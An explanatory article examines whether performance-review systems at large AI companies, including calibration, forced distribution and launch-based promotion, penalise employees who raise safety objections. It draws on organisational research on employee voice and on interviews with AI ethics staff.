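# Do performance reviews at AI labs suppress or surface safety dissent?

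## How a performance review works and where a safety objection meets it

A performance review is the periodic judgement of an employee's work that feeds into pay, promotion and dismissal. Large technology companies and the companies that build the most capable AI systems typically run one once or twice a year. Staff at the AI companies are often the first to notice that a model behaves dangerously, or that a team has cut a test short to meet a release date, and some of them object. Safety dissent means raising a safety concern at work, or arguing that the company should slow, change or stop a launch or a training run. The manager who hears the objection may also propose the objector's rating a few months later, so a disagreement about a product can affect how the employee is judged.

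### One review cycle

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large AI company argues in November for delaying a model's release because a test of its hacking abilities is unfinished. The release slips by three weeks, and the engineer's performance review begins in January.

The review begins with the engineer's self-assessment. *Talent Assessment*, a page in the software company GitLab's public handbook, set aside 12 to 23 January 2026 for this step. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon asks its corporate staff to list three to five accomplishments that show their best work. A finished release is easier to present as an accomplishment than persuading the team to wait for a test to be completed, particularly if the test then found nothing.

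Colleagues comment next. Sourcegraph, another software company with a public handbook, collects comments from people at several levels and in several areas of the organisation, which is called 360-degree feedback. Sourcegraph's *Impact review cycles* argues that a wider circle of reviewers gives a more accurate picture and can reveal weaknesses the employee has missed. The invented engineer's reviewers may include people who lost three weeks to the delay and a tester who was grateful for the time.

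The manager then proposes a rating and takes it to calibration, a meeting in which managers compare proposed ratings across teams and adjust them. GitLab's *Calibration* describes a series of these meetings: team managers finish by mid-February, group managers finish by the end of the month, and a wider set of managers meets in March. A member of the personnel department joins the final round and enters the results. The engineer attends none of these meetings, so managers who have never worked with the engineer hear about the November argument in the manager's words, if at all. The manager could honestly say that the engineer "caught a gap in our testing" or "held up the release."

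Some companies also use a forced distribution, a rule that a set share of staff must receive low ratings. If 10 people in a group of 100 must be rated low, a manager can move one of them up only by moving someone else down. The meeting therefore focuses on comparing people near the cutoff, where a small doubt about someone's judgement or teamwork can decide a rating. Raising a safety objection is unlikely to lead to a low rating for a star performer, but it could well decide the rating of someone ranked ninth or eleventh from the bottom.

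Promotions may follow the same timetable as performance reviews. For its 2026 financial year, GitLab merged promotion nominations with the assessment window, when managers also rate employees' potential for growth. A promotion case needs evidence that the person can handle a bigger job, and a reviewer can see a contested objection as a sign of independence or of a lack of independence. The company then uses the ratings to set pay rises, bonuses and stock grants.

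An employee with a low rating may then receive an improvement plan, a written list of targets they must meet within a set time to keep their job. Companies sometimes skip this step. Meta dismissed about 3,600 people in early 2025 in what Fortune (2025) called a cull of "so-called 'low performers'".

### What Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Most of what outsiders know about performance reviews at Google and Meta comes from internal memos that reached the press. Even less is public about reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of it comes from job adverts.

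Google reviews its staff once a year through a system called Google Reviews and Development (GRAD). It dropped twice-yearly reviews in 2022, after a survey in which only 53% of staff considered them time well spent, according to Fortune (2022). GRAD has five ratings: Not Enough Impact, Moderate Impact, Significant Impact, Outstanding Impact and Transformative Impact. Each has its own multiplier for bonus and stock, according to Jackson's *Google to Cut Bonuses for Underperforming Staff Under New Rewards Framework* (2025). Google told staff in a 2025 email that it would increase the "ratings distribution guidance" it gives leaders for Outstanding Impact, and would pay for this by slightly reducing the multipliers for Significant and Moderate Impact (quoted in HR Grapevine, 2025).

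Google and some of its workers disagree about whether this kind of guidance amounts to a forced distribution. When GRAD was new, Google asked managers to place 6% of employees, roughly 10,000 people, in the low categories, up from 2% under the old system. Victor's *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers* attributed those figures to people with knowledge of the system. The Alphabet Workers Union still wants Google to end ratings that, workers say, follow quotas. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reported in July 2026 that Google has denied forcing particular distributions and says it assesses people individually. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because a target that managers can miss with a good explanation is formally guidance, but a manager who does not want to give that explanation will treat it as a quota.

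Meta introduced a system named Checkpoint for 2026, with two ratings a year. Mediaweek quoted the internal memo, which came to light through Business Insider, and The HR Digest gave the figures for the lower ratings:

| Rating at Meta | Expected share of staff | Bonus multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% |
| Excellent | about 70% | 115% |
| Needs Improvement | about 7% | up to 50% |
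| Not Meeting Expectations | about 3% | no bonus |

A few people at the very top can receive 300%. Stock grants depend on the average of the year's two ratings, so one bad half-year lowers the annual award. The published figures are expected shares, and they don't show how strictly Meta holds each group of managers to them.

OpenAI has not published a rating scale, criteria or the share of staff it expects at each rating. In an advert from about August 2025, it sought someone to run its "cyclical performance evaluation process" and to manage promotions with "transparency and fairness". A March 2026 advert for a *Senior Talent & Succession Program Manager* mentions performance-related bonuses for eligible staff and reserves the company's right to change pay at any time based on individual performance. Ojstersek (2026), who interviewed the head of engineering for ChatGPT, described career growth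 at the company as continuous and based on feedback, impact and judgement "rather than fixed promotion cycles". This is slightly at odds with the adverts, though a company can review people on a schedule and promote them at other times.

Anthropic has likewise published no scale, criteria or shares. In August 2025 it was looking for someone to build performance systems "from the ground up", according to its job advert *Performance Programs Lead*. By June 2026 it had a programme for a new hire to take over. Its advert *Performance and Talent Program Manager* lists twice-yearly review cycles, shorter "performance pulses", promotions and calibration among the duties. Outsiders cannot tell from this how a manager should rate an employee who delayed a release, whether the reason was sound or turned out to be mistaken.

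### Four points where an objection can matter

A performance review starts from a definition of achievement, which shapes everything that managers later compare. All five of Google's ratings measure "impact", and Meta gives its Outstanding rating for "outsized impact". Preventing a bad release can count as impact, but a launch is easier to point to, and interviews with AI ethics staff suggest that companies promote people for launches. In its adverts, Anthropic defines the impact it values as advancing "steerable, trustworthy AI". An objector there could cite that definition, though managers may not apply it in calibration meetings.

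Staff at Meta adapted quickly to a new review criterion. Early in 2026 the company began to judge employees partly on how much they used AI tools, according to heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*. Engineers ran up their use of tokens, the units of text in which AI usage is measured, and by September an internal memo had told managers to return to judging the quality and real effect of the work, according to Sina's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (2026). Although the episode did not concern safety, it suggests that if reviews gave credit for well-founded objections, staff would raise more of them, and probably some padded ones too.

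A manager who rates an employee and also answers for a release date has a personal interest in that employee's safety objection. Researchers on employee voice, the academic term for speaking up at work, have studied how managers rate people who speak up. Calibration could correct a manager's grudge because other managers can ask for evidence, but only if there is evidence to show them. After Google moved to yearly reviews, it told managers to hold quarterly performance talks and record the results, but some wrote a single sentence or delivered the summary late, current and former employees told The Information. Google staff also complained of receiving "support check-ins", conversations that often precede a low rating, with two weeks left to improve, Recruiting News Network reported. When the written record is that thin, neither a fair manager nor a wronged employee can easily show why a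 rating fell.

Reviewers can also see the delay an objection causes far more easily than the harm it prevents. They can measure a three-week delay and what it cost the company, but even the objector cannot prove that a prevented harm would have occurred. If the company overrules an engineer who correctly warns that a release carries a 5% chance of serious failure, the release will still go well in 19 cases out of 20, and the engineer will seem to have worried about nothing. A reviewer who judges by outcomes will therefore mark down accurate warnings about rare events most of the time. Reviewers could avoid this by judging the quality of the engineer's reasoning at the time, but that takes more work. Even when a failure does occur, it may surface long after the rating for that half-year is final.

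Finally, a bad rating can cost an employee a lot of money at AI companies, where pay is very high. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, a record for a technology start-up (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Anthropic's staff cost the company over $100,000 per person per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). Neither figure measures how much pay depends on ratings, but Meta's bonus rules give some indication. In 2023, Meta cut the bonus multiplier for its second-lowest rating from 85% to 65%, and staff generally took that rating as a hint to look for another job (Fortune, 2023). The equivalent multiplier is now 50% at most.

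### What an objection might cost: an invented example

Suppose that an engineer who keeps quiet has a 10% chance of a low rating, and that objecting raises the chance to 20%. Suppose also that a low rating costs $200,000 in lost bonus and stock. The expected cost of objecting is the rise in probability multiplied by the loss:

(0.20 − 0.10) × $200,000 = $20,000

These numbers are invented but not entirely arbitrary. The starting 10% equals the combined share of Meta's two lowest ratings, and $200,000 is about 13% of OpenAI's average stock pay for a year. Most of a $200,000 loss would have to come from stock, because the bonus is too small to account for it. With a target bonus of $60,000, for example, falling from Excellent to Needs Improvement under Meta's multipliers would cut the bonus from $69,000 to at most $30,000. The doubling of the risk from 10% to 20% matters most, and it is purely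 an assumption.

The benefit can be estimated with equally invented figures. If the objection lowers the chance of a $50 million harm by two percentage points, its expected benefit is $1 million, fifty times what it costs the engineer. Almost none of that reaches the engineer. An engineer who owns one hundred-thousandth of the company gains $10, and only if the company would have borne the whole loss. If the harm would have fallen on users or the public, the engineer's financial gain is close to zero.

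People object anyway, out of conscience or professional pride, or because they expect their manager to thank them. A review system can also encourage objections by giving credit for good ones. If making a good objection raised the engineer's chance of a top rating by ten percentage points, and that rating paid an extra $200,000, the engineer would expect to gain $20,000 by objecting.

Engineers act on what they believe the risk is. An engineer who thinks that objecting raises the chance of a low rating to 50% expects it to cost $80,000, even if the true figure is still $20,000.

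### Three questions to ask of the evidence

That gap between belief and fact is one reason to keep three questions apart:

1. Do people who object get lower ratings?
2. Do people stay silent because they expect to?
3. Do objections that are made change decisions?

A company could in principle use its own files to check whether objecting affects ratings, by comparing employees who objected with employees who didn't but had similar jobs and earlier ratings. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have published no such comparison. Even if one showed no penalty, the review system could still be punitive. If the employees with the most to fear keep quiet, the objectors in the files will mostly be people with secure positions or sympathetic managers, and their ratings will look fine.

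Silence leaves no record, so researchers have to ask people about it in surveys or interviews and accept that the answers are people's own accounts of their motives. Silence can also outlast its cause. A single dismissal may produce a chilling effect, in which colleagues who believe it was a punishment stay silent, even if the company had a legitimate reason.

Whether an objection influences a decision is separate from both. A company might never punish objectors and still release every product on schedule. Another might delay a launch because of a warning, then give the person who raised it a poor rating for being difficult, which gives other engineers a reason to keep quiet.

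## Do managers give lower ratings to people who object?

Managers tend to give higher ratings to employees who suggest improvements. They rate employees who warn that something is wrong less favorably, and in some studies rate them below colleagues who defended the existing plan. The main studies took place in restaurants, insurance offices and classrooms, so applying their findings to an AI company involves some guesswork.

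### Restaurant managers who challenged their supervisors

Some of the clearest evidence of a penalty for objecting comes from *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) by Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. Burris distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy, practice or strategy, from supportive voice, which aims to preserve it. An engineer who asks to delay a planned release is using challenging voice, and a colleague who argues for keeping the date is using supportive voice.

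Burris first collected data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. The managers rated themselves on statements such as "I challenge my District Manager to deal with problems around here." According to a summary by the Institute for PR, supervisors gave higher ratings to those who used supportive voice, and more often rated those who used challenging voice as poor performers. Because managers reported their own behavior and supervisors rated their performance, a supervisor's fondness for a manager could not have inflated both measures. But the survey can't show that objecting caused the low ratings. A manager whose restaurant is in trouble has more to complain about and may also be doing a worse job.

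Burris then ran two experiments. In the first, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager, read about an employee who used either challenging or supportive voice, and evaluated that employee. They rated the challenging employee as a worse performer, less loyal and more threatening than the supportive one, and were less inclined to adopt the challenging employee's ideas. In the second, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a small bookshop chain's new music department. Team members who used challenging voice again tended to get lower evaluations and less support for their ideas.

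Burris's explanation is that a manager may take an objection as a sign that the employee isn't committed to the team, or as a threat to the manager's own authority. Either interpretation can lower a rating without the manager deciding to punish anyone. The manager would then sincerely tell a calibration meeting that the employee had a weak half-year.

Burris's experiments compared people who objected with people who spoke up in support. They did not test silence, which is also an option for an engineer, so they don't show that objecting is worse than saying nothing. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up, cites work by Weiss and Morrison (2019) in which colleagues gave higher status to people who spoke up than to people who stayed silent.

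### Studies in which speaking up pays

Most of the research on ratings that Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed found that employees who speak up get higher ratings. Whiting and colleagues, whose 2008 and 2012 papers are part of this research, argue that supervisors see speaking up as effort beyond the job description and reward it.

Employees who speak up more tend to get higher subjective performance ratings, but there is little evidence that they do better on objective measures. *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, by Thomas and colleagues (2010). The meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.59 between speaking up and subjective ratings, after a correction for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so 0.59 is strong for research on people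 at work. The correlation with objective measures was only 0.09, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and very few studies had such measures.

Managers may give people who speak up more credit than their output justifies. But many researchers ask the same manager how often an employee speaks up and how well the employee performs, and a manager who likes someone will tend to give high marks for both. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a manager's general liking for an employee correlates at 0.77 with each score, and that nothing else connects the two scores. They will then correlate at 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.59, even if speaking up has no effect on ratings. Favouritism alone could therefore, in principle, produce the whole result.

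Some of the conflict comes from the questionnaires. One of the most widely used, which Van Dyne and LePine published in 1998, has six items. Three of them are about keeping informed about issues where one's opinion might be useful, getting involved in the quality of working life, and encouraging others to get involved. Burris used almost the same three items to measure *supportive* voice. So Burris counted half of what other researchers called speaking up as support for the status quo, which helps explain why they reached different conclusions about whether managers reward speaking up. The overlap also slightly weakens Burris's restaurant survey, because those three items describe an engaged employee and don't measure whether the employee defends a policy.

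### Suggestions and warnings

Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) drew a distinction that resolves more of the disagreement. Promotive voice means proposing an improvement, and prohibitive voice means pointing out a risk or objecting to a practice. The engineer in the invented case would be using promotive voice by proposing a faster way to run hacking tests, and prohibitive voice by saying that the model shouldn't go out until the current test is finished. Liang and colleagues expected warnings to be riskier for the speaker, because a warning can obscure the speaker's good intentions and make the listener defensive.

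*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) pooled the available studies and found that employees who made more suggestions had better job performance, while those who gave more warnings had worse. Suggestions and warnings combined had a moderate positive association with job performance, but it was no longer statistically significant after controlling for how well employees did their core tasks and how much they helped out beyond those tasks.

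This explains why so many studies find that speaking up benefits employees. Nieberle and Fladerer point out that most researchers measured suggestions, even when their theory was about speaking up in general. Safety dissent is largely warnings, so an AI company that cites this research to reassure its staff would mostly be citing evidence about suggestions.

The evidence on warnings is thinner, and Nieberle and Fladerer call it mixed. The negative association in the meta-analysis is also a correlation, and it could arise even if managers rate fairly, because teams with serious problems produce more warnings and worse results. A dislike of warnings also can't explain everything Burris found, since suggestions can challenge the status quo too.

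Many experiments can't separate the effect of criticising a plan from the effect of proposing an alternative, because the fictional employee does both. Adding a solution may make a warning safer for the employee. Whiting and colleagues (2012) found that people liked an employee more when they offered a solution than when they only identified a problem. However, Nieberle and Fladerer describe research in which messages that mixed a concern with a suggestion were received less well than messages that contained only one, apparently because managers had to work harder to process them. A safety tester often has no solution to offer except waiting until the test is finished.

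Warnings may also affect what colleagues write in a 360-degree review. In three studies summarised by Nieberle and Fladerer, Chen and Treviño (2022) found that a co-worker's ethical suggestions left people feeling moved or inspired and led them to voice support. Ethical warnings left people tense, worried or afraid, and did not lead to the same support. But Bain and colleagues (2021) found that when a co-worker publicly endorsed someone's suggestion or warning, both the speaker and the co-worker gained status.

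### What the manager notices

The quality of an objection affects how managers respond to it. Brykman and Raver (2021) defined a high-quality contribution as well reasoned, feasible, novel and aimed at the organisation's interests, and found that higher quality led to better performance evaluations. This is reassuring for an engineer with a well-argued case, but a correct safety objection can still do badly on feasibility and novelty. A manager with a fixed release date may not consider a delay feasible, and the engineer may need to repeat the objection until someone acts, by which time it is no longer novel.

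Newton (2018), in *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice*, pointed out that the usual questionnaires measure how often an employee speaks up, so they give the same score to someone who raises ten different problems and someone who raises one problem ten times. Newton suggested that managers might tune out a person who keeps raising the same issue, as if that person were "crying wolf", or might give in to make it stop. Either seems plausible at an AI company, and an engineer's rating could suffer even if the manager gives in.

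Managers and employees can also disagree about how much the employee spoke up. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, Burris, Detert and Romney (2013) asked 7,578 employees of a national restaurant chain and their 335 general managers how much the employees spoke up, then looked at performance ratings and dismissals. Employees did well when they and their manager agreed that they spoke up a lot. They did worse if they thought they spoke up more than their manager did, and better if they thought they spoke up less.

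An engineer who mentions a risk in three meetings may think they gave three warnings, while the manager remembers a passing comment. Going by these results, that engineer would be worse off than one whose manager had registered every warning. But the misunderstanding itself may not be what causes the low rating. People who overestimate how much they contribute may also overestimate other things about their work, and a manager who already thinks little of an employee may not listen. A dated written record could settle what the engineer said, but it would not make the manager value the warnings.

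When managers ask for concerns, it should be safer to raise them, but employees may also get less credit for doing so. In a field study and an experiment with almost 1,000 professionals from India and the United States, Park, Tangirala and Hussain found that the more managers asked for input, the less they rewarded employees for giving it. Maryland Smith's *The Unintended Consequences of Asking for Employee Input* (2022) explains that managers seem to reward initiative, and see less of it in someone who answers a request. A lab that invites objections before every launch could therefore treat good ones as routine, which is still much better than punishing people for them but wouldn't help anyone get promoted.

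### Why some managers feel threatened

Managers who doubt their own ability appear to react worse to objections than confident ones. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) tested this with a scenario in which a manager proposes a plan and a team member raises concerns and suggests a different one. According to Nieberle and Fladerer's summary, managers with little confidence in their own leadership were less willing to ask the employee for opinions in future, partly because they were defensive. Yet a struggling manager has the most to gain from a warning. A company that promotes strong researchers into management before they feel ready could have quite a few such managers.

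Managers also react differently depending on how an employee objects. They feel more threatened by an objection made in public than in private, and they react badly when an employee goes over their head. They respond better to an objection phrased as a question. An engineer could follow all of this by asking the manager in private whether the hacking test will be done in time. But other research in the same review found that managers are more likely to act on a concern when the employee states it directly, because they understand it better. The engineer's question may therefore be easier to ignore than a direct warning.

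The finding about going over a manager's head is awkward for companies that set up a reporting channel, such as a hotline or compliance office, for raising concerns outside the line of management. Using one differs slightly from writing to the manager's boss, but the manager may not see much difference.

Experiments may exaggerate how much an objection threatens a manager. Nieberle and Fladerer note that the employee in a typical scenario objects to something the manager has just proposed, so the objection is partly about the manager. At a large AI company, executives may have chosen the release date, and a team's manager may privately share an engineer's doubts about it. The objection would then threaten the manager less, at least until someone holds the manager responsible for a delay.

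Recent work suggests that employees can offset the threat of their objections by being useful to their manager. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two studies by Smith and colleagues. The first surveyed 143 business students in China who managed people at work, and 266 of their employees, three times over six weeks. The second asked 528 adults in the United States to imagine leading a company and decide how far to empower an employee. In both, leaders gave less power to employees who challenged the status quo, because they saw those employees as a threat. The effect disappeared when the employee also helped the leader a lot, for example with a heavy workload.

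The researchers measured how much leaders empowered people, not how leaders rated their performance, although empowerment may influence who gets the projects that later earn good ratings. They advise employees to be helpful as well as critical. That is sensible advice for an individual but a poor basis for a safety system. A tester whose job is to find faults in other teams' models has few chances to help those teams' managers in other ways, and this doesn't make the tester's warnings less accurate.

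A close relationship with the manager doesn't seem to offer the same protection. Charlice Hurst and colleagues, whose work the University of Notre Dame described in 2019, expected employees on good terms with their manager to give more warnings, and managers to welcome those warnings. They gave 214 employees a hypothetical decision and asked whether they would raise a concern or point out an opportunity. They then told 55 leaders that two of their own employees had each sent a message, and asked the leaders to divide 100 points between the messages to show their interest in each.

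Both expectations were wrong. Employees with good relationships with their managers were less likely to raise a risk, perhaps because they had more to lose. Managers were more accepting of warnings from people they were not close to, provided those people held a higher rank. The study measured managers' interest in a message, not how they would later rate the sender, and the decisions were hypothetical. Huang and colleagues (2018) found that a manager's relationship with an employee did affect how the manager judged the quality of the employee's contributions. The two results are compatible if managers are generally more receptive to employees they are close to, but closeness makes both sides reluctant to harm the relationship with bad news.

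### Why people keep quiet

Many employees say they hold back. UT Austin News' *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) cites a study by Ryan and Oestreich in which 70% of 260 people from various industries hesitated to raise problems or suggest improvements because they feared repercussions. James Detert, who has often worked with Burris, found that only 51% of employees at a very large multinational felt safe speaking up most of the time. These figures are old, and people may be more comfortable blaming fear than admitting indifference. In the same article, an assistant vice president at a credit union recalled an employee who waited until her last day of work to air a complaint because she hadn't felt safe doing so earlier.

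People don't need to have seen anyone punished to feel this way. The subtitle of Detert and Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) refers to "taken-for-granted rules of self-censorship at work". For instance, an employee might have a rule against correcting the boss in front of others and apply it to a new boss who would have welcomed the correction. Such rules have some basis in how managers react to public objections, but an employee who always follows a rule never finds out when it is wrong.

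Hurst's team found that most of the employees believed it was important to frame things positively for their manager, but only about a third of the managers said they preferred messages framed that way. The employees may have been too cautious. The managers may also have seen themselves too favorably, and the experiments on threat give some reason to suspect this.

Fear keeps some employees silent, but a research summary from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) cites evidence that apathy may be a more common reason, since people who doubt that speaking up will change anything see little point in it. At an AI company, protecting objectors' ratings would therefore help an engineer who is afraid to object, but not one who is sure the company will release the model anyway.

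Employees have some grounds for this pessimism too. In Burris's experiments, people who challenged the status quo got lower ratings and less support for their ideas. At Dell, staff had submitted more than 4,800 ideas to an internal website by 2009, and the company had carried out about 150 of them, or 3%. Burris warned that employees who see their ideas disappear will stop offering them. Many of the ideas may have been poor, so the low adoption rate is not necessarily a bad sign, but people still need to hear what happened to theirs.

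Whom employees tell also matters. An earlier study by Detert and others, which Burris and colleagues describe, found that business units did better when employees took their ideas to leaders and worse when they took them to co-workers, who had less power to act. Telling only a co-worker about a safety concern is probably the least useful way to raise it, even though it is the safest for the employee.

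How a manager responds to one objection affects whether the employee raises another. Nieberle and Fladerer report that when managers turned an idea down, employees kept speaking up only if the manager explained the decision considerately. Some managers responded to a good idea by telling the employee to carry it out, and the extra work made employees regret speaking up and less likely to do it again. An engineer who reports a gap in a model's testing, and then has to fill it on top of a normal workload, may not report the next one.

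Giving warnings is also tiring in itself. Lin and Johnson (2015) followed employees over time and found that making suggestions left them less depleted, while giving warnings left them more depleted and therefore less likely to speak up later. So when an employee stops giving warnings, the company can't assume that somebody retaliated against them for raising a concern, or that the problems have gone away.

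This research doesn't settle whether the design of the review system changes how much people speak up. It has concentrated on personalities, attitudes, managers' behaviour and the general climate at work, and seems to include no direct tests of forced distribution. The findings on threat suggest that forced distribution would make people less likely to speak up. Near a cutoff, a vague sense that an engineer is disloyal can decide the rating. Colleagues who compete for the same ratings would also have less reason to back each other's warnings in public.

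That prediction could be wrong. Engineers might raise more concerns under forced distribution if they thought doing so would set them apart from their colleagues. Companies change their quotas often enough to test it. For example, when Google reportedly raised its target for low ratings, it could have counted the concerns employees raised before and after, and checked whether any drop was larger among people close to the cutoff.

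## What AI ethics staff say their companies reward

Between 2019 and 2023, people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies told researchers that their employers rewarded product launches and growth in a few closely watched metrics. They said preventing harm seldom earned credit, and some thought pushing for a delay endangered their careers. Unlike the restaurant and classroom studies, these accounts come from the technology industry. But the researchers had no access to anyone's performance ratings, and they did the interviews before the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, took their present form.

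### Three sets of interviews

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them did some "responsible AI" work, the industry's term for making AI systems fair, explainable and accountable. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs. Of the three studies, this is the most useful on performance reviews, because the interviewers asked what each company's review and pay system was meant to encourage and what it actually encouraged.

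Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. They found people through their own list, referrals from interviewees and LinkedIn's suggestions. Most of the 25 were current or former ethics workers, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The team also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. The interviewees' employers had from about 6,000 staff to hundreds of thousands, so they did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both far smaller at the time. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

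Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly serve other businesses. The researchers left out legal and policy staff because they wanted people who dealt directly with product teams.

### Work that doesn't count in a review

Interviewees told Rakova and colleagues that performance reviews did not account for responsible-AI work, so it was hard or impossible to get credit for it. One said that volunteers "had trouble figuring out how to put this work" into their evaluations. Most commonly, people said their companies measured them on work that brought in revenue. Some tried to make a financial case for responsible-AI work, pointing out that a problem is much cheaper to fix before a launch than after. A small number had responsible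 AI written into their paid role, and a few companies had begun to reward staff for taking risks for the public good.

Work that earns no credit can lower a rating even if nobody resents it. Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of the year checking a model for bias, and the review ignores that work. The engineer is then judged on four-fifths of a year's work against colleagues who get credit for a full year. Under a forced distribution, that could be enough for a low rating, and the manager could truthfully say that the bias work had nothing to do with it.

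*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal, cites an unnamed former Google employee who asked to work on fairness in machine learning. The employee said they were routinely discouraged, to the point that it affected their performance review, and that managers complained it got in the way of their "real work". Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority, but the article includes no response about the review. The article does not report that the employee objected to a product, but this is the only account in this group of sources in which someone links ethics work to their own rating.

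### How a launch target turns a warning into a cost

Many of the companies that Ali and colleagues heard about used a "North Star" metric to guide their work, a headline number such as revenue or monthly users that every team tries to raise. Executives also set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff had to persuade them to spend some of both.

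In a hypothetical example, a team's target for January to March is two launches, each expected to add 1% to monthly users. In early March, with the second model already trained, an ethics reviewer finds that it works badly for speakers of one dialect. Collecting better data takes four weeks, so the launch moves to April. The team reports one launch and 1% growth, half its target. Some users get a better product, but the team has no target for that. Everyone on the team goes into the next performance review with a missed target, knowing that the reviewer's finding caused it.

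The length of the delay hardly matters in this example. If the launch was due on 28 March, a one-week delay would have left the team as far short of its quarterly target as a four-week delay.

The reviewer's timing matters far more. If the reviewer had joined at the design stage, the team could have collected the data while it built everything else. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that early consultations went well, but that teams often came to them only after training a model. Because the target penalises delays, teams hurry and have little reason to invite a reviewer early. Late reviews then cause longer delays, which make reviewers look like obstacles.

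Ethics staff also struggled to quantify the harm they wanted to prevent. An intern the researchers call James had to look for proof that a large platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. James saw no such concrete evidence during the internship. The company already had a way to measure the growth a launch would bring, although that growth was also a forecast.

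Product teams feared that fairness changes would make their models less accurate, but Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said that in practice they didn't. Someone once told Dave that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a North Star metric would change everything. Microsoft later tried something similar for security by making it part of every employee's review. But metrics can also mislead. Engineers who were given tools for measuring fairness asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them what would make the model fair.

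Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. James had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on people they knew, so they lost allies with each reshuffle. A reshuffle could also affect a rating, since a new manager may know that a launch was late but not have heard the warning that explains why.

Several interviewees described personal risk. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Dave left an employer after realising that if a serious problem emerged near a launch, Dave would have to be the whistleblower, with no protection. Many cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020, as evidence of the risk to people from marginalised backgrounds. Whatever the reasons for her departure, people at other companies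 were still citing it years later, which is consistent with a chilling effect.

Ali and colleagues are more tentative about promotions than about launches. They write that companies were "likely" to evaluate people on their contribution to the headline metrics, and that promotions were therefore at stake when someone held up a launch. This is a reasonable inference from how the companies set goals, but the study doesn't describe anyone who lost a promotion because of a delayed launch.

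### Negotiating with a product team

By 2023 some companies had formal ethics reviews before a release, but product teams usually still had the last word. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about being brought in to reduce the risks of a major launch and being told, "You have 3 months before we ship." The scientist's findings would not change the date. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

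Ethics staff did win concessions. In one dispute over a generative AI product, they wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team refused because it considered the feature exciting and easy to sell. It kept the feature but eventually accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the product. Objections can thus change a product without stopping it, and a study that counted only cancelled launches would miss such changes.

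Legal risk was the most effective argument. One interviewee said that one lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. Ethics staff also had more influence during a public crisis, or when they could present a problem as a product defect. A product manager said that if ethics work would significantly hurt the product and there was no legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

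Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them build a better product. Presenting a warning as a suggestion is probably wise given the research on prohibitive voice, but it doesn't help someone who has concluded that the product shouldn't launch.

Ethics staff can be overruled without being silenced, and some thought product managers *should* decide. One was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but said that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done", because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Ahlawat and colleagues report little about performance ratings, but they mention that ethics staff may worry about how the company will judge them for projects that reach few users.

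Google approved a launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 despite open objections from staff. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, according to the Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. The next month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had found that Bard wasn't ready, people familiar with the matter said. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. Ethics employees said that speaking up had become futile, but Bloomberg did not report what happened to the objectors' performance ratings.

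### Promotion for launches at Google

Former Google employees have complained for years that the company promotes people for launching things. Michael Lynch, an engineer there for four years, gave a detailed account in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018). Managers couldn't promote their own staff at the time. Committees of senior engineers and managers made the decision from a packet of colleagues' recommendations, design documents and short essays. Lynch wrote that the committees had never heard of the candidate until the day they decided.

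Lynch had several times put projects on hold for weeks or months to help a teammate whose launch was at risk. In the written record, this made the teammate look like a leader and suggested that Lynch's own work could wait. The committee turned down Lynch's first application, partly because it couldn't see Lynch's impact on Google. A committee of strangers protects candidates from a manager with a grudge, but if it gave so little credit for rescuing a launch, someone who had delayed one would have found it very hard to persuade.

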